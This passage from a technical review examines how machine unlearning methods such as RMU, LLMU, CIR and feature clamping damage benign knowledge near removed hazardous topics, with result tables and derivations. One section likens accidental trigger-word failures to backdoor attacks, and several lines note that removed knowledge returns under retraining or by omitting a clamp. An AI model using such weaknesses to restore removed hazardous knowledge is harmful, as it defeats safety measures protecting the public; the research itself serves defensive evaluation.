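| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
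| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

RMU is the clearest case of a loss that standard benchmarks miss. After RMU, the model's score on ARC-easy, a test of school science, fell only from 81.3% to 81.2%, and its TruthfulQA score did not change. But when asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, the model produced a string of unconnected words.

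The damage from the other methods was easier to detect. LLMU lowered the ARC-easy score from 79.9% to 69.2% and the MT-Bench score by 1.6 points, so anyone who looked beyond MMLU would have seen that something was wrong. TruthfulQA scores rose under all three methods, but those methods had used TruthfulQA as the retain set, so the rise doesn't show that general ability was preserved.

Much of the damage seems to come at the end of training. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 prompts (4%), and it averaged 7.01 on the adjacent questions. After 740 steps it gave no harmful answers, but its average had fallen to 3.45. Stopping at 600 steps would have preserved most of the nearby knowledge but left two harmful answers, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those answers are.

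### What the 98.7% means

The 98.7% is 74 out of 75 questions, all of which were chosen because the model had already answered them with gibberish, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. It does show that a search can find dozens of these failures, and that the judge still rated the answers as very bad when it scored them with a different prompt.

The reinforcement-learning search can find questions on which a lightly damaged model scores nearly as low as a badly damaged one. For example, after 400 steps, an early stage of LLMU, the model averaged 7.16 on adjacent questions, almost as high as the original. The search still found a set of questions on which the model averaged only 1.71.

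The 45.7% for adjacent questions is better evidence of how often the model fails, since nobody chose those questions by looking at its failures. But it comes from only 105 questions, so its sampling error is about ten points either way. The questions were also meant to use terms on the border between general biology and expert virology, so the figure is little evidence of how often the model would fail on a student's question about photosynthesis.

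The latent questions show something about where the losses are. For the three methods applied to harmful exchanges, they ranged over cooking, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell if a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model mostly repeated the word "here". For RMU, the search stayed within virology, vaccines and related treatments, although its starting questions included general ones from Wikipedia. This suggests that RMU's damage is more local, which would fit its steady scores on general tests.

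GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, did the filtering and graded the final answers, so a quirk in that one model could affect every stage. Ko and colleagues checked this for LLMU by repeating the unlearning with three random seeds and using three judges. All three judges recorded an average fall of a little over two points on the adjacent questions. Their agreement is reassuring even though they all came from OpenAI, because gibberish is easy to recognise. The results varied more between runs. The standard deviation after unlearning was about two points, close to the size of the average fall, so a single run is a poor guide to how much damage a method will do.

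Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, provide an independent check with a fixed set of questions. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, spread over the same expert topics as WMDP. They did not search for failures. Zephyr-7B after RMU had these scores in biology:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7% | 57.6% |
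| MMLU, school and college biology | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Safe questions near the removed material | 98% | 47% |

The middle row shows that reporting MMLU scores for the affected subject would not have corrected the misleading average here. Those scores fell by three points, while scores on the nearby questions fell by 51. In cybersecurity, the model's score on the nearby questions fell from 96% to 46%.

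An expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but nobody with comparable expertise checked the biology ones. The original model's score of 98% also suggests that the questions were easier than "expert-level" implies. If so, the result counts more heavily against RMU, because the model lost things it had known well. Zephyr scored between 26% and 67% on the nearby biology questions after the other four methods that Diamant and colleagues tried, and the method that left it at 67% had removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge.

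*RA$^2$* (October 2026) describes unlearning methods that preserve MMLU scores but leave the model failing the same benign task when the prompt also contains a name, a citation or another cue closely related to the removed subject. *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) reports that unlearning changed answers to retained questions more when the model's activations for those questions were closer to its activations for the forget set.

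### Attempts to fill the holes

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the LLMU model the answers it had lost. The first was ordinary fine-tuning (gradient descent) on the questions they had found. The second brought the model's predictions on those questions back towards the original's by minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. They then ran the reinforcement-learning search again to look for new failures.

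| LLMU model | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions | Latent questions used in the repair | Newly found latent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 3.45 | – | 1.13 |
| Gradient descent | 10% | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| KL divergence | 90% | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both repairs restored the adjacent answers completely. But the KL version also brought back harmful answers to 45 of the 50 prompts, even though the repair questions were harmless. The easiest way for the model to match the original's predictions on hundreds of ordinary questions was probably to become more like the original in general.

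Gradient descent brought back only five harmful answers, but the new search then found many new holes, and 65.5% of the answers to the new questions got the lowest score. After the KL repair, which largely returned the model to its original state, this share was only 15%. The difference is evidence that the search does not produce near-total failure in every model.

In the second approach, Ko and colleagues added the questions to the retain set and reran the unlearning from the start. They did this three times, adding newly found questions each time. No harmful answers came back. The average on the adjacent questions rose from 3.45 to 6.15 in the first round, fell to 2.45 in the second, and rose to 4.66 in the third, so after the second round the model did worse on them than with no repair. The average on newly found latent questions stayed between 1.06 and 1.14 throughout.

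The model still did poorly on many questions in the retain set. After the first round, its average score on the 600 latent questions it had just been trained to keep rose from 1.11 to 2.25, but 62% of the answers still scored below 2. Omissions from the retain set therefore explain only part of the loss.

Ko and colleagues conclude that developers need to predict which benign knowledge is at risk before they start unlearning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) addresses this problem by using groups of Wikipedia passages to study which forget sets are likely to cause damage.

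### When one word sets off the failure

Some losses don't depend on the subject of the question. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. For example, in an anatomy question about a damaged facial nerve, they replaced one incorrect list of symptoms with the virus's name.

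This should make a question slightly easier, because the new option is plainly wrong. The unmodified Zephyr-7B improved from 58.4% to 59.8%, but all nine unlearned versions got worse. The table shows four of them, along with a remedy the researchers propose. NPO and DPO both treat the original answers to forget prompts as rejected, and DPO also gives the model a preferred answer such as "I don't know".

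| Method | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name | The same, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO with a squared-error retain loss | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

One irrelevant term reduced the DPO model's performance to the level of guessing. Few people would include a virus in a list of nerve symptoms, but people do paste in emails and articles full of words unrelated to their question. A model whose knowledge of hacking has been removed might have trouble summarising a company's letter to its customers if the letter mentions ransomware, though the experiment did not test this.

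Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a chosen trigger makes a model misbehave. Unlearning does something similar by accident, because it trains the model to connect terms in the forget set with scrambled activations. When one of those terms appears in a harmless question, it scrambles the model's activations there too.

The mathematical version treats the stray term as noise. Suppose that it changes the activations z of a harmless question to z + ε, where ε is small and follows a normal distribution with variance η in every direction. The change Δ in the model's output is then approximately

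$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\, J^{\top}J)$$

where J measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in z. A term that disturbs the activations more therefore makes the output more erratic. Lengthening RMU's target vector should have this effect, and in the experiments it did lower accuracy on questions with the virus name. This is awkward, since unlearning at deeper layers needs a longer vector to work.

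The proposed remedy adds a little random noise to the activations that serve as targets for the retain texts. The model then learns to tolerate small disturbances around ordinary questions. A theorem gives the approximate probability that this cancels the harm from a forget-set term:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\|g^{\text{per}}\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

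Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and g and g^per measure how sensitive the model's loss is without and with the term. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half. This is a weak guarantee, and the improvement in the table is better evidence for the method. Too much noise lowers accuracy again, and the hazardous knowledge also returns faster when someone retrains a model treated this way.

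### Nearness in meaning and nearness in wording

The virus experiment changes the wording of a question but keeps its subject far from the removed material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a test designed to compare similarity in wording directly with similarity in subject. It covers four topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and each topic has 25 facts for the model to forget.

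Peleg and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of the shuttle disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. The questions the model should still answer fall into 16 tiers by how close they are in meaning to the forgotten facts. The nearest tier covers the same subject but not the disaster itself, such as the shuttle's earlier flights. Separate groups of questions share only the words or only the sentence form of the forgotten facts. The researchers used a conventional training set that included neither the nearest tier nor these separate groups.

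| Questions to keep | Example | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest facts | The year of the Challenger's first flight | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared words only | The depth of the Challenger Deep | 70.0% | 56.0% |
| Shared form only | Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, in seconds | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| More distant topics (tiers 6 to 15) | Other accidents and space missions | 47.6% | 44.8% |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | 86.0% | 84.0% |

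Someone who tested only the general questions would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. The nearest tier probably has only 25 questions, since its scores move in steps of four points, but a fall from 44% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

The model trained with RMU reacted to every "Challenger" but not to "challenger", so its reaction had little to do with knowledge of the shuttle disaster. When Peleg and colleagues asked it to double the first letter of "Challenger", it wrote "Answer" over and over.

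The same model had also not properly forgotten the disaster. It revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, but 80% once the questions included some that identified the disaster only by clues, such as its date. It could no longer give the year of the shuttle's first flight but could still report details of the explosion. The overreaction to the name and the failure to forget probably come from the same shallow rule.

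Peleg and colleagues got better results by adding SUITE's closer questions and look-alikes to the training data. With GradDiff, an older method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the average score over all the questions to keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the untouched model. RMU still failed to remove the facts with this training set.

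They also propose their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topics and to keep its original predictions elsewhere. After JensUn++ removed all four topics in turn, the model revealed 3% of the facts under the worst phrasing, down from 95%. Its score on the nearest facts fell only from 44.0% to 38.7%. Four other methods left that score between 17% and 31%, while the MMLU score stayed within a point of the original 58% for all five methods.

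This is more encouraging than the repairs by Ko and colleagues, perhaps partly because SUITE sets the boundary before unlearning starts, whereas the repairs patched holes after a search had found them. But SUITE's task is easier than removing threats or cruelty, because it comes with a list of 25 facts for each topic. In a second model, JensUn++ lowered the score on the nearest facts from 38.7% to 29.3%, so the loss there is smaller but still present.

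### Facts that both sets contain

SUITE keeps the facts to forget apart from the facts to keep, but real documents often mix them. For example, a newspaper may demand that a company remove the newspaper's article about an earthquake from a model, although Wikipedia describes the same earthquake. The model should then lose the newspaper's wording and anything only the newspaper reported, but retain the fact that the earthquake happened.

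*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation. It uses five documents about 120 invented professors, each document in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to remove one document. A model trained only on the other four would know the 60 shared professors but not the 12 who appear only in the removed document.

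DUSK therefore has the independent standard that most safety work lacks, and losing the shared professors is clearly collateral loss. Seven measures cover the possible errors:

- how much of the document's exact wording the model can still reproduce
- what it knows about the 12 professors unique to that document
- what it knows about the 60 shared professors
- what it knows about the professors unique to the other documents
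- how well it does on general tests, including MMLU
- whether traces of the removed document remain detectable in its predictions
- whether its behaviour on the retained documents has changed

Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. These often removed the wording of the targeted documents, but none reliably separated the facts found only in those documents from the facts also found elsewhere. Some methods erased facts that four other documents supported, while others left facts in the model that they should have removed.

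A forget set for threats would have the same problem. A collection of extortion emails also contains ordinary information about bank transfers, deadlines and data protection law, and a novel about a blackmailer contains much besides blackmail. The overlap can be large. When Ko and colleagues filtered their 1,000 safe questions about terms from the papers in the biology forget set, only 105 remained. They think this is mainly because the papers contain so much harmless text that could help answer the questions. Under their fourth condition, losing that harmless knowledge counts as intended, so their figures for RMU probably leave out much of what a biology student would miss.

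## Why does removing one subject damage its neighbours?

Unlearning damages neighbouring subjects mainly because a language model uses many of the same activations and weights for the removed subject and its neighbours. Researchers call this sharing entanglement and had long assumed that it makes removing one subject without damaging others harder. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) were the first to test this assumption directly, in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, and their results support it. The damage also depends on which texts the retain set contains and on how the model first learnt the facts.

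### What two facts can share

Suppose an unlearning method makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model could get there by forgetting which city is the capital, what "capital" means, or that a name should follow "is". The forget loss does not favour the first of these over the others. The example comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*.

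A short calculation shows when another fact suffers. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the fact to forget, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this loss fastest. Let g_n be the same for a neighbouring fact. A small step of gradient ascent, of size η, changes the weights by ηg_f, so the neighbour's loss changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_n \approx \eta \, g_n \cdot g_f$$

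The neighbour is unharmed if its gradient is perpendicular to the target's. If the two gradients have the same length and direction, the neighbour's loss rises as fast as the target's.

Sondej and Yang measured how closely such updates align in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The update that removes "The capital of France is Paris" was 84% similar to the one that removes "The capital of Spain is Madrid". For more distant facts, such as what diamond is made of, the similarity was around 8%. These figures predict the effect of one small step, so they don't show that a model made to forget Paris would forget Madrid too. But they suggest why a model might lose basic virology along with a weapons protocol, since texts about those two subjects have much more in common than texts about diamonds and capitals.

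### Training a model to keep biology separate

To test whether entanglement causes the damage, researchers need models that were trained on the same texts but differ in how much structure subjects share within the network. Wybitul and colleagues made such models with a training method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGTM to confine a subject to a small part of the network during training, so that developers could delete that part afterwards.

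Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and hidden units, which process one token at a time. For biology, SGTM reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer. Training then treats articles in three ways:

| Articles | What happens during training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model reads with all its weights, but training cancels every update outside the biology part | The biology part |
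| A random 10% of the others | Training switches the biology part off while the model reads | Everything else |
| The remaining 90% | Ordinary training | All |

Training on the biology articles doesn't change the rest of the network, and training on the 10% makes the rest work without the biology part. The remaining 90% may include articles on medicine or farming that contain some unlabelled biology. Much of what the network learns from this material also ends up in the biology part, an effect called absorption. Once that part specialises in a subject, further text on the subject mostly changes the weights there.

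Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part reserved for Spanish, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

Another experiment compared SGTM with filtering as ways to remove biology from models trained on English Wikipedia. One filter dropped only the biology articles, while a stricter one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology than either filter, and its loss on the three related subjects fell between theirs. It also made training on general knowledge 5 or 6% less efficient.

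Even with the narrower filter, the model had a higher loss on the related subjects than a model trained on everything. No unlearning had been applied to the filtered model. It was worse at medicine because it was trained on less biology, much as Glarou and Jaggi's models became worse at biology when trained on less medicine. Some damage to neighbours therefore occurs because one subject depends on another, and no removal tool could avoid it. The tool causes the rest, which less entanglement should reduce.

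### The controlled test

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. They used SGTM only to vary the entanglement, so they did not delete the biology part afterwards.

To check that it had done so, they took 1,024 articles from each pair of subject groups and averaged each article's final-layer activations into a single point. They then used three measures of how far apart the two groups' clouds of points were. The first compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that also captures differences in shape. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far the points of one cloud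 would have to move to match the other.

On all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. It moved only about two-thirds as far from medicine, chemistry and the environment. As a control, the researchers compared these three subjects with the more distant ones, which SGTM does not try to separate from them. The two groups also drifted apart, but three to four times less.

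The researchers then used three methods to make the models unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially for tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on other subjects as usual. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) pushes the weights as a whole away from their original values while training on the retain set. RMU scrambles activations on the forget set. For every model and method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds each. They stopped a run once the model was slightly worse at biology than one that had never read the biology articles, because any further loss would only be general damage.

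They compared the models at equal forgetting, when the biology loss had risen by 0.4. At that point, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token in a biology article has fallen by about a third. The table shows how much more the unseparated model lost elsewhere than the most separated ones:

| Method | Distant subjects | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
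| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear pattern |

The effect has the same direction for all three methods on the distant subjects, which is good evidence that entanglement matters. It is weak for WDR, where the error ranges overlap, possibly because WDR doesn't use the forget set. WDR disturbs the weights in general and relies on the retain set to repair everything except biology, so where the biology knowledge was in the weights may matter less.

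The related subjects suffered more spillover than the distant ones, partly because they are closer to biology and partly because no method's retain set included their texts. Under WGA, separation helped them as much as the distant subjects. Under RMU, the six models' results largely overlapped. This is unfortunate, because RMU is the method with the best evidence of damage to nearby subjects. Wybitul and colleagues point out that RMU did by far the least damage in their experiment, perhaps too little for them to see an ordering. On the distant subjects, it did about a hundredth of the damage WDR did, so the fourfold improvement there reduced a loss that was already very small.

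### What else SGTM may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. Most obviously, it also changes where the model stores its knowledge, pushing biology into a few reserved heads and units. Damage might be easier to contain there even if the final activations were no further apart. The design rules out differences in the training data or the unlearning method, but it can't separate the effect of entanglement from the effect of where knowledge is stored.

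The relationship is also not entirely gradual. The models fell into two groups, one with up to 40% of SGTM steps and one with at least 60%. The 20% model belonged to the less separated group, but under RMU it did about as well as the more separated models. There was only one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs could explain such exceptions.

The results above concern one subject in very small models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* provides some evidence from larger ones, based on research with the research group AE Studio. Their method, GRAM, adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and trains only that group on texts about the subject. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. AE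 Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* adds that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

SGTM and GRAM both require developers to choose the subjects before training. In a model that already exists, the subjects are as entangled as ordinary training left them.

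### How the model first learnt the facts

Part of the damage comes from how the training texts present the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, mostly family relationships such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". All the models learnt the same facts, but from differently written texts. The researchers then tried to remove some of the facts.

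They plotted how much of the knowledge to keep survived as the knowledge to forget declined, and used the area under the curve as a score. A perfect method would score 1, while a score of 0.5 means that both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate. These are the results for gradient ascent:

| How the model learnt the facts | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| One separate text per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
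| Three wordings of the facts to forget, one of the others | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings of the facts to keep, one of the others | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs that mix facts to forget with facts to keep | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same paragraphs, but with everything about some people to forget | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

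When a paragraph mixed the targeted fact with other details about a person, gradient ascent did not work, because it removed the other details as quickly as the targeted one. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of what was lost, even though the facts still shared a paragraph. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on interwoven facts may attach all of them to the person's name, so removing one disturbs the others.

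The problem remained when Wu and colleagues used GradDiff, which also trains the model on the facts it should keep. For Llama 2 7B, GradDiff scored 0.52 to 0.56 on the mixed paragraphs, compared with about 0.64 when the model had learnt each fact separately.

Wu and colleagues found that a fact was harder to remove cleanly if it appeared in several wordings. This is discouraging for the removal of common knowledge, because most things that a model learns from the internet appear in far more than three wordings. Threats have no fixed wording, and they pose a second problem because they often appear among harmless material. But the study covered only facts that models learnt in fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for pretraining.

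One practical suggestion is to rephrase training texts and keep facts that someone may later want removed apart from the rest. Such requests are difficult to foresee. For example, celebrities may disagree about whether a model should forget the family details in their Wikipedia articles.

### A retain set from the same subject

Li and colleagues chose Wikitext as RMU's retain set because RMU worked less well with harmless texts on biology and computing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, comparing RMU, Adaptive RMU and their own variant, SRMU, on Zephyr-7B. The WMDP column averages the biology and cybersecurity scores, and all scores are percentages.

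| Method | MMLU, Wikitext | WMDP, Wikitext | MMLU, same subject | WMDP, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 28.4 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0 | 26.0 | 51.2 | 43.5 |
| SRMU | 57.1 | 27.2 | 52.5 | 37.7 |

When the retain set came from the same subject as the forget set, RMU left most of the hazardous knowledge in place and did more damage to general knowledge. The two sets pulled similar activations in different directions. They shared about 21% of their individual words in biology and about 28% in cybersecurity. So RMU uses Wikitext as its retain set partly because hazardous and harmless knowledge of the same subject are entangled.

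SRMU tries to move only those parts of an activation that matter for the forget set. For each of the numbers that make up an activation, it compares the average on forget texts, v_f, with the average on retain texts, v_r. The version that worked best calculates the importance of each number as

$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. SRMU scales these values so that the largest is 1, then sets a target for the activations on forget texts:

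$$T = c\,(V \odot I)$$

Here V is a random list of plus and minus ones, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and c sets the overall size. Numbers that are much more active on hazardous texts get a target far from zero, and the others get a target near zero. This still changes the others, but it seems fairly harmless, since the model's scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero as a test.

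The importance values seem to help. With Wikitext as the retain set, giving every number the same importance lowered the MMLU score from 57.1% to 51.7%, though it also removed slightly more hazardous knowledge. The +1s and −1s contribute less, since replacing them with random numbers between 0 and 1 while keeping the importance values gave almost the same results.

Chen and colleagues say that SRMU "remains effective" when the forget and retain sets overlap, but their results are weaker than that suggests. The treated model kept over 40% of its original margin above guessing on WMDP and lost six points on MMLU. With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU's advantage over RMU on MMLU was only 0.2 points. The paper measures benign knowledge only by the MMLU average, so the results don't show whether a retain set of biology papers preserved any knowledge of virology.

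### Removing what is common before the update

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the method that Sondej and Yang developed, acts on the update itself. The weights in part of a layer form a matrix W. For each token t in a forget text, this part receives an activation a_t, and the calculation of the update produces a gradient g_t for its output. The update to W is the sum of the products of the two:

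$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

If the same part later receives the activation a from a harmless text, its output changes by

$$\Delta W a = \eta \sum_t g_t\, (a_t \cdot a)$$

The change is large when the harmless activation resembles those from the forget text, and zero when it is perpendicular to all of them. In the two-capitals example, the activations are very similar, so an update for one sentence strongly affects the other.

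CIR therefore removes the common part of the activations before computing the update. It finds their average, then their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. It subtracts whatever lies along the average, which leaves a′, and then whatever lies along the first k components:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot \text{PC}_i)\,\text{PC}_i$$

The method removes components that are common across the texts from both the activations and the gradients. It assumes that whatever the texts share, such as grammar or the general idea of a virus, is irrelevant to the dangerous fact, so the remainder should be specific to that fact. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that the exact numbers made little difference within a wide range.

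The tests of CIR used Llama 3.1 8B, with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The forget set had three short sentences per question, written to contain as little harmless text as possible, which greatly reduced the damage. Ordinary forget sets consist largely of harmless text, so cleaner ones might help other methods too. The retain set consisted of web pages on biology or computing, which are much closer to the subject being removed than Wikitext is.

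To limit the damage, the researchers stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither of the two older methods lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers allowed those methods a 3% rise. CIR still removed much more than they did. This is the best result for preserving harmless knowledge among the methods here, but loss on general Wikipedia text, like an MMLU average, could hide damage to introductory virology.

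The size of CIR's advantage depends on which version of the paper one reads. The claims concern how far each method lowered WMDP accuracy as measured after an attempt to retrain the lost knowledge, compared with the best older method:

| Where the claim appears | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the preprint | Over 30 times | Over 30 times |
| Main text of the preprint | 80 times | 30 times |
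| NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* | 30 times | 6 times |

Such ratios are unstable because the older methods lowered accuracy so little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so if CIR's reduction was 80 times as large, the best older method lowered accuracy by about one point at most. A change of a point or two would alter the ratio greatly. The safer conclusion is that CIR worked on these questions and the older methods mostly did not.

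Sondej and Yang also warn that CIR's main assumption suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness. The fact that one chemical stabilises a particular toxin rarely appears in text, but deception appears often, so CIR might class the patterns behind deception as common and leave them untouched. Cruelty and threats would pose the same problem. In *RepSelect* (2026), Sondej, Yang and Mahdi developed a related method that removes common components from the weight updates, and tested it on abusive tendencies as well as biology.

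### Clamping single features

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes only when dangerous material appears. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are strongly active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents a recognisable concept, such as viruses or refusals. Clamping a feature means fixing it at a chosen value regardless of the text.

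Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They discarded every feature that was often active on harmless biology papers. From the rest, they selected the features most often active on the biology forget set.

An earlier version of the method clamped a selected feature to a negative value whenever it was above zero. That happened too often, because features are rarely exactly zero even on unrelated text. Khoriaty and colleagues raised the threshold and called the result Clamp Prime. A second version, Refusal Clamp, clamps one other feature, associated with refusals, to a negative value whenever any selected feature is above the threshold.

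The test of harmless knowledge used MMLU questions about history, geography, human aging and computer science. The last column shows how much of the original margin above 25%, the score expected from guessing, remained.

| Method | WMDP biology | Harmless subjects | Share of harmless margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 58.6% | 57.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 93% |
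| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 88% |

Clamping removed somewhat more hazardous knowledge than RMU but damaged harmless knowledge more. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results by multiplying the share of the harmless margin kept by the share of the hazardous margin removed. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82 and RMU 0.81, a difference too small to mean much. The score also gives both shares equal weight, which a hospital or a weapons inspector would be unlikely to do.

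Of the harmless subjects, only human aging is at all close to biology. Khoriaty and colleagues note that their method may have a slight advantage there, because they chose the features using safe biology papers, while their version of RMU used only Wikitext. A test on introductory virology would show whether choosing features this way protects the knowledge closest to what was removed. Clamping works only while the developer controls the running model, since anyone with a copy of the weights can leave the clamp out.

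## What does linear concept erasure guarantee, and what else does it remove?

Linear concept erasure, like clamping, edits a model's activations while it runs. It guarantees that no linear predictor can predict the chosen concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess. It also removes part of any other concept whose signal overlaps with the chosen one, and a short formula gives the size of that part. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, and a language model's own layers are nonlinear.

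### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose researchers label many texts as cruel or harmless and record the model's activation for each. The cruel texts form one cloud of points and the harmless texts form another. If the clouds have different centres, the direction from one centre to the other carries information about cruelty.

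A linear predictor can read such a direction. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant b:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The score rises as the activation moves in the direction of w and stays the same when the activation moves at right angles to w. Most research on erasure assumes that models store concepts as directions, or as small groups of directions.

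### Why equal averages are enough

Let Z be 1 for a cruel text and 0 for a harmless one, and let the loss L measure how bad a prediction is. Linear guardedness means that the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant guess:

$$\inf_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot X+b,\ Z)\big] = \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\ Z)\big]$$

Here inf is the lowest value that any choice of w and b can approach. The equation must hold for every convex loss, meaning one where the average penalty for several predictions is never less than the penalty for their average. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

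*LEACE* proves that this condition holds exactly when cruel and harmless texts have the same average activation. If the averages are equal, replacing each text's activation with its class average gives every text the same activation, so a linear predictor gives them all the same score. Because the loss is convex, this replacement can't raise the predictor's expected loss. The predictor's original loss was therefore no lower than that of the best constant guess.

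If the averages differ, a linear predictor can always do better than the best constant guess. Under cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, tilting the constant predictor slightly towards the average of the cruel texts lowers the loss, because the slope of the loss in that direction depends on the gap between the two averages.

An equivalent condition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a share p of the texts is cruel, and m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the cruel and harmless texts, then

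$$\text{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The covariance between representations and concept labels is zero exactly when every class has the same average representation. An eraser therefore only has to make this covariance zero, and engineers can calculate the eraser from labelled examples without training a classifier.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits would make the averages equal. The crudest is to replace every activation with zeros, which also destroys everything else. LEACE (Least-squares Concept Erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

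$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

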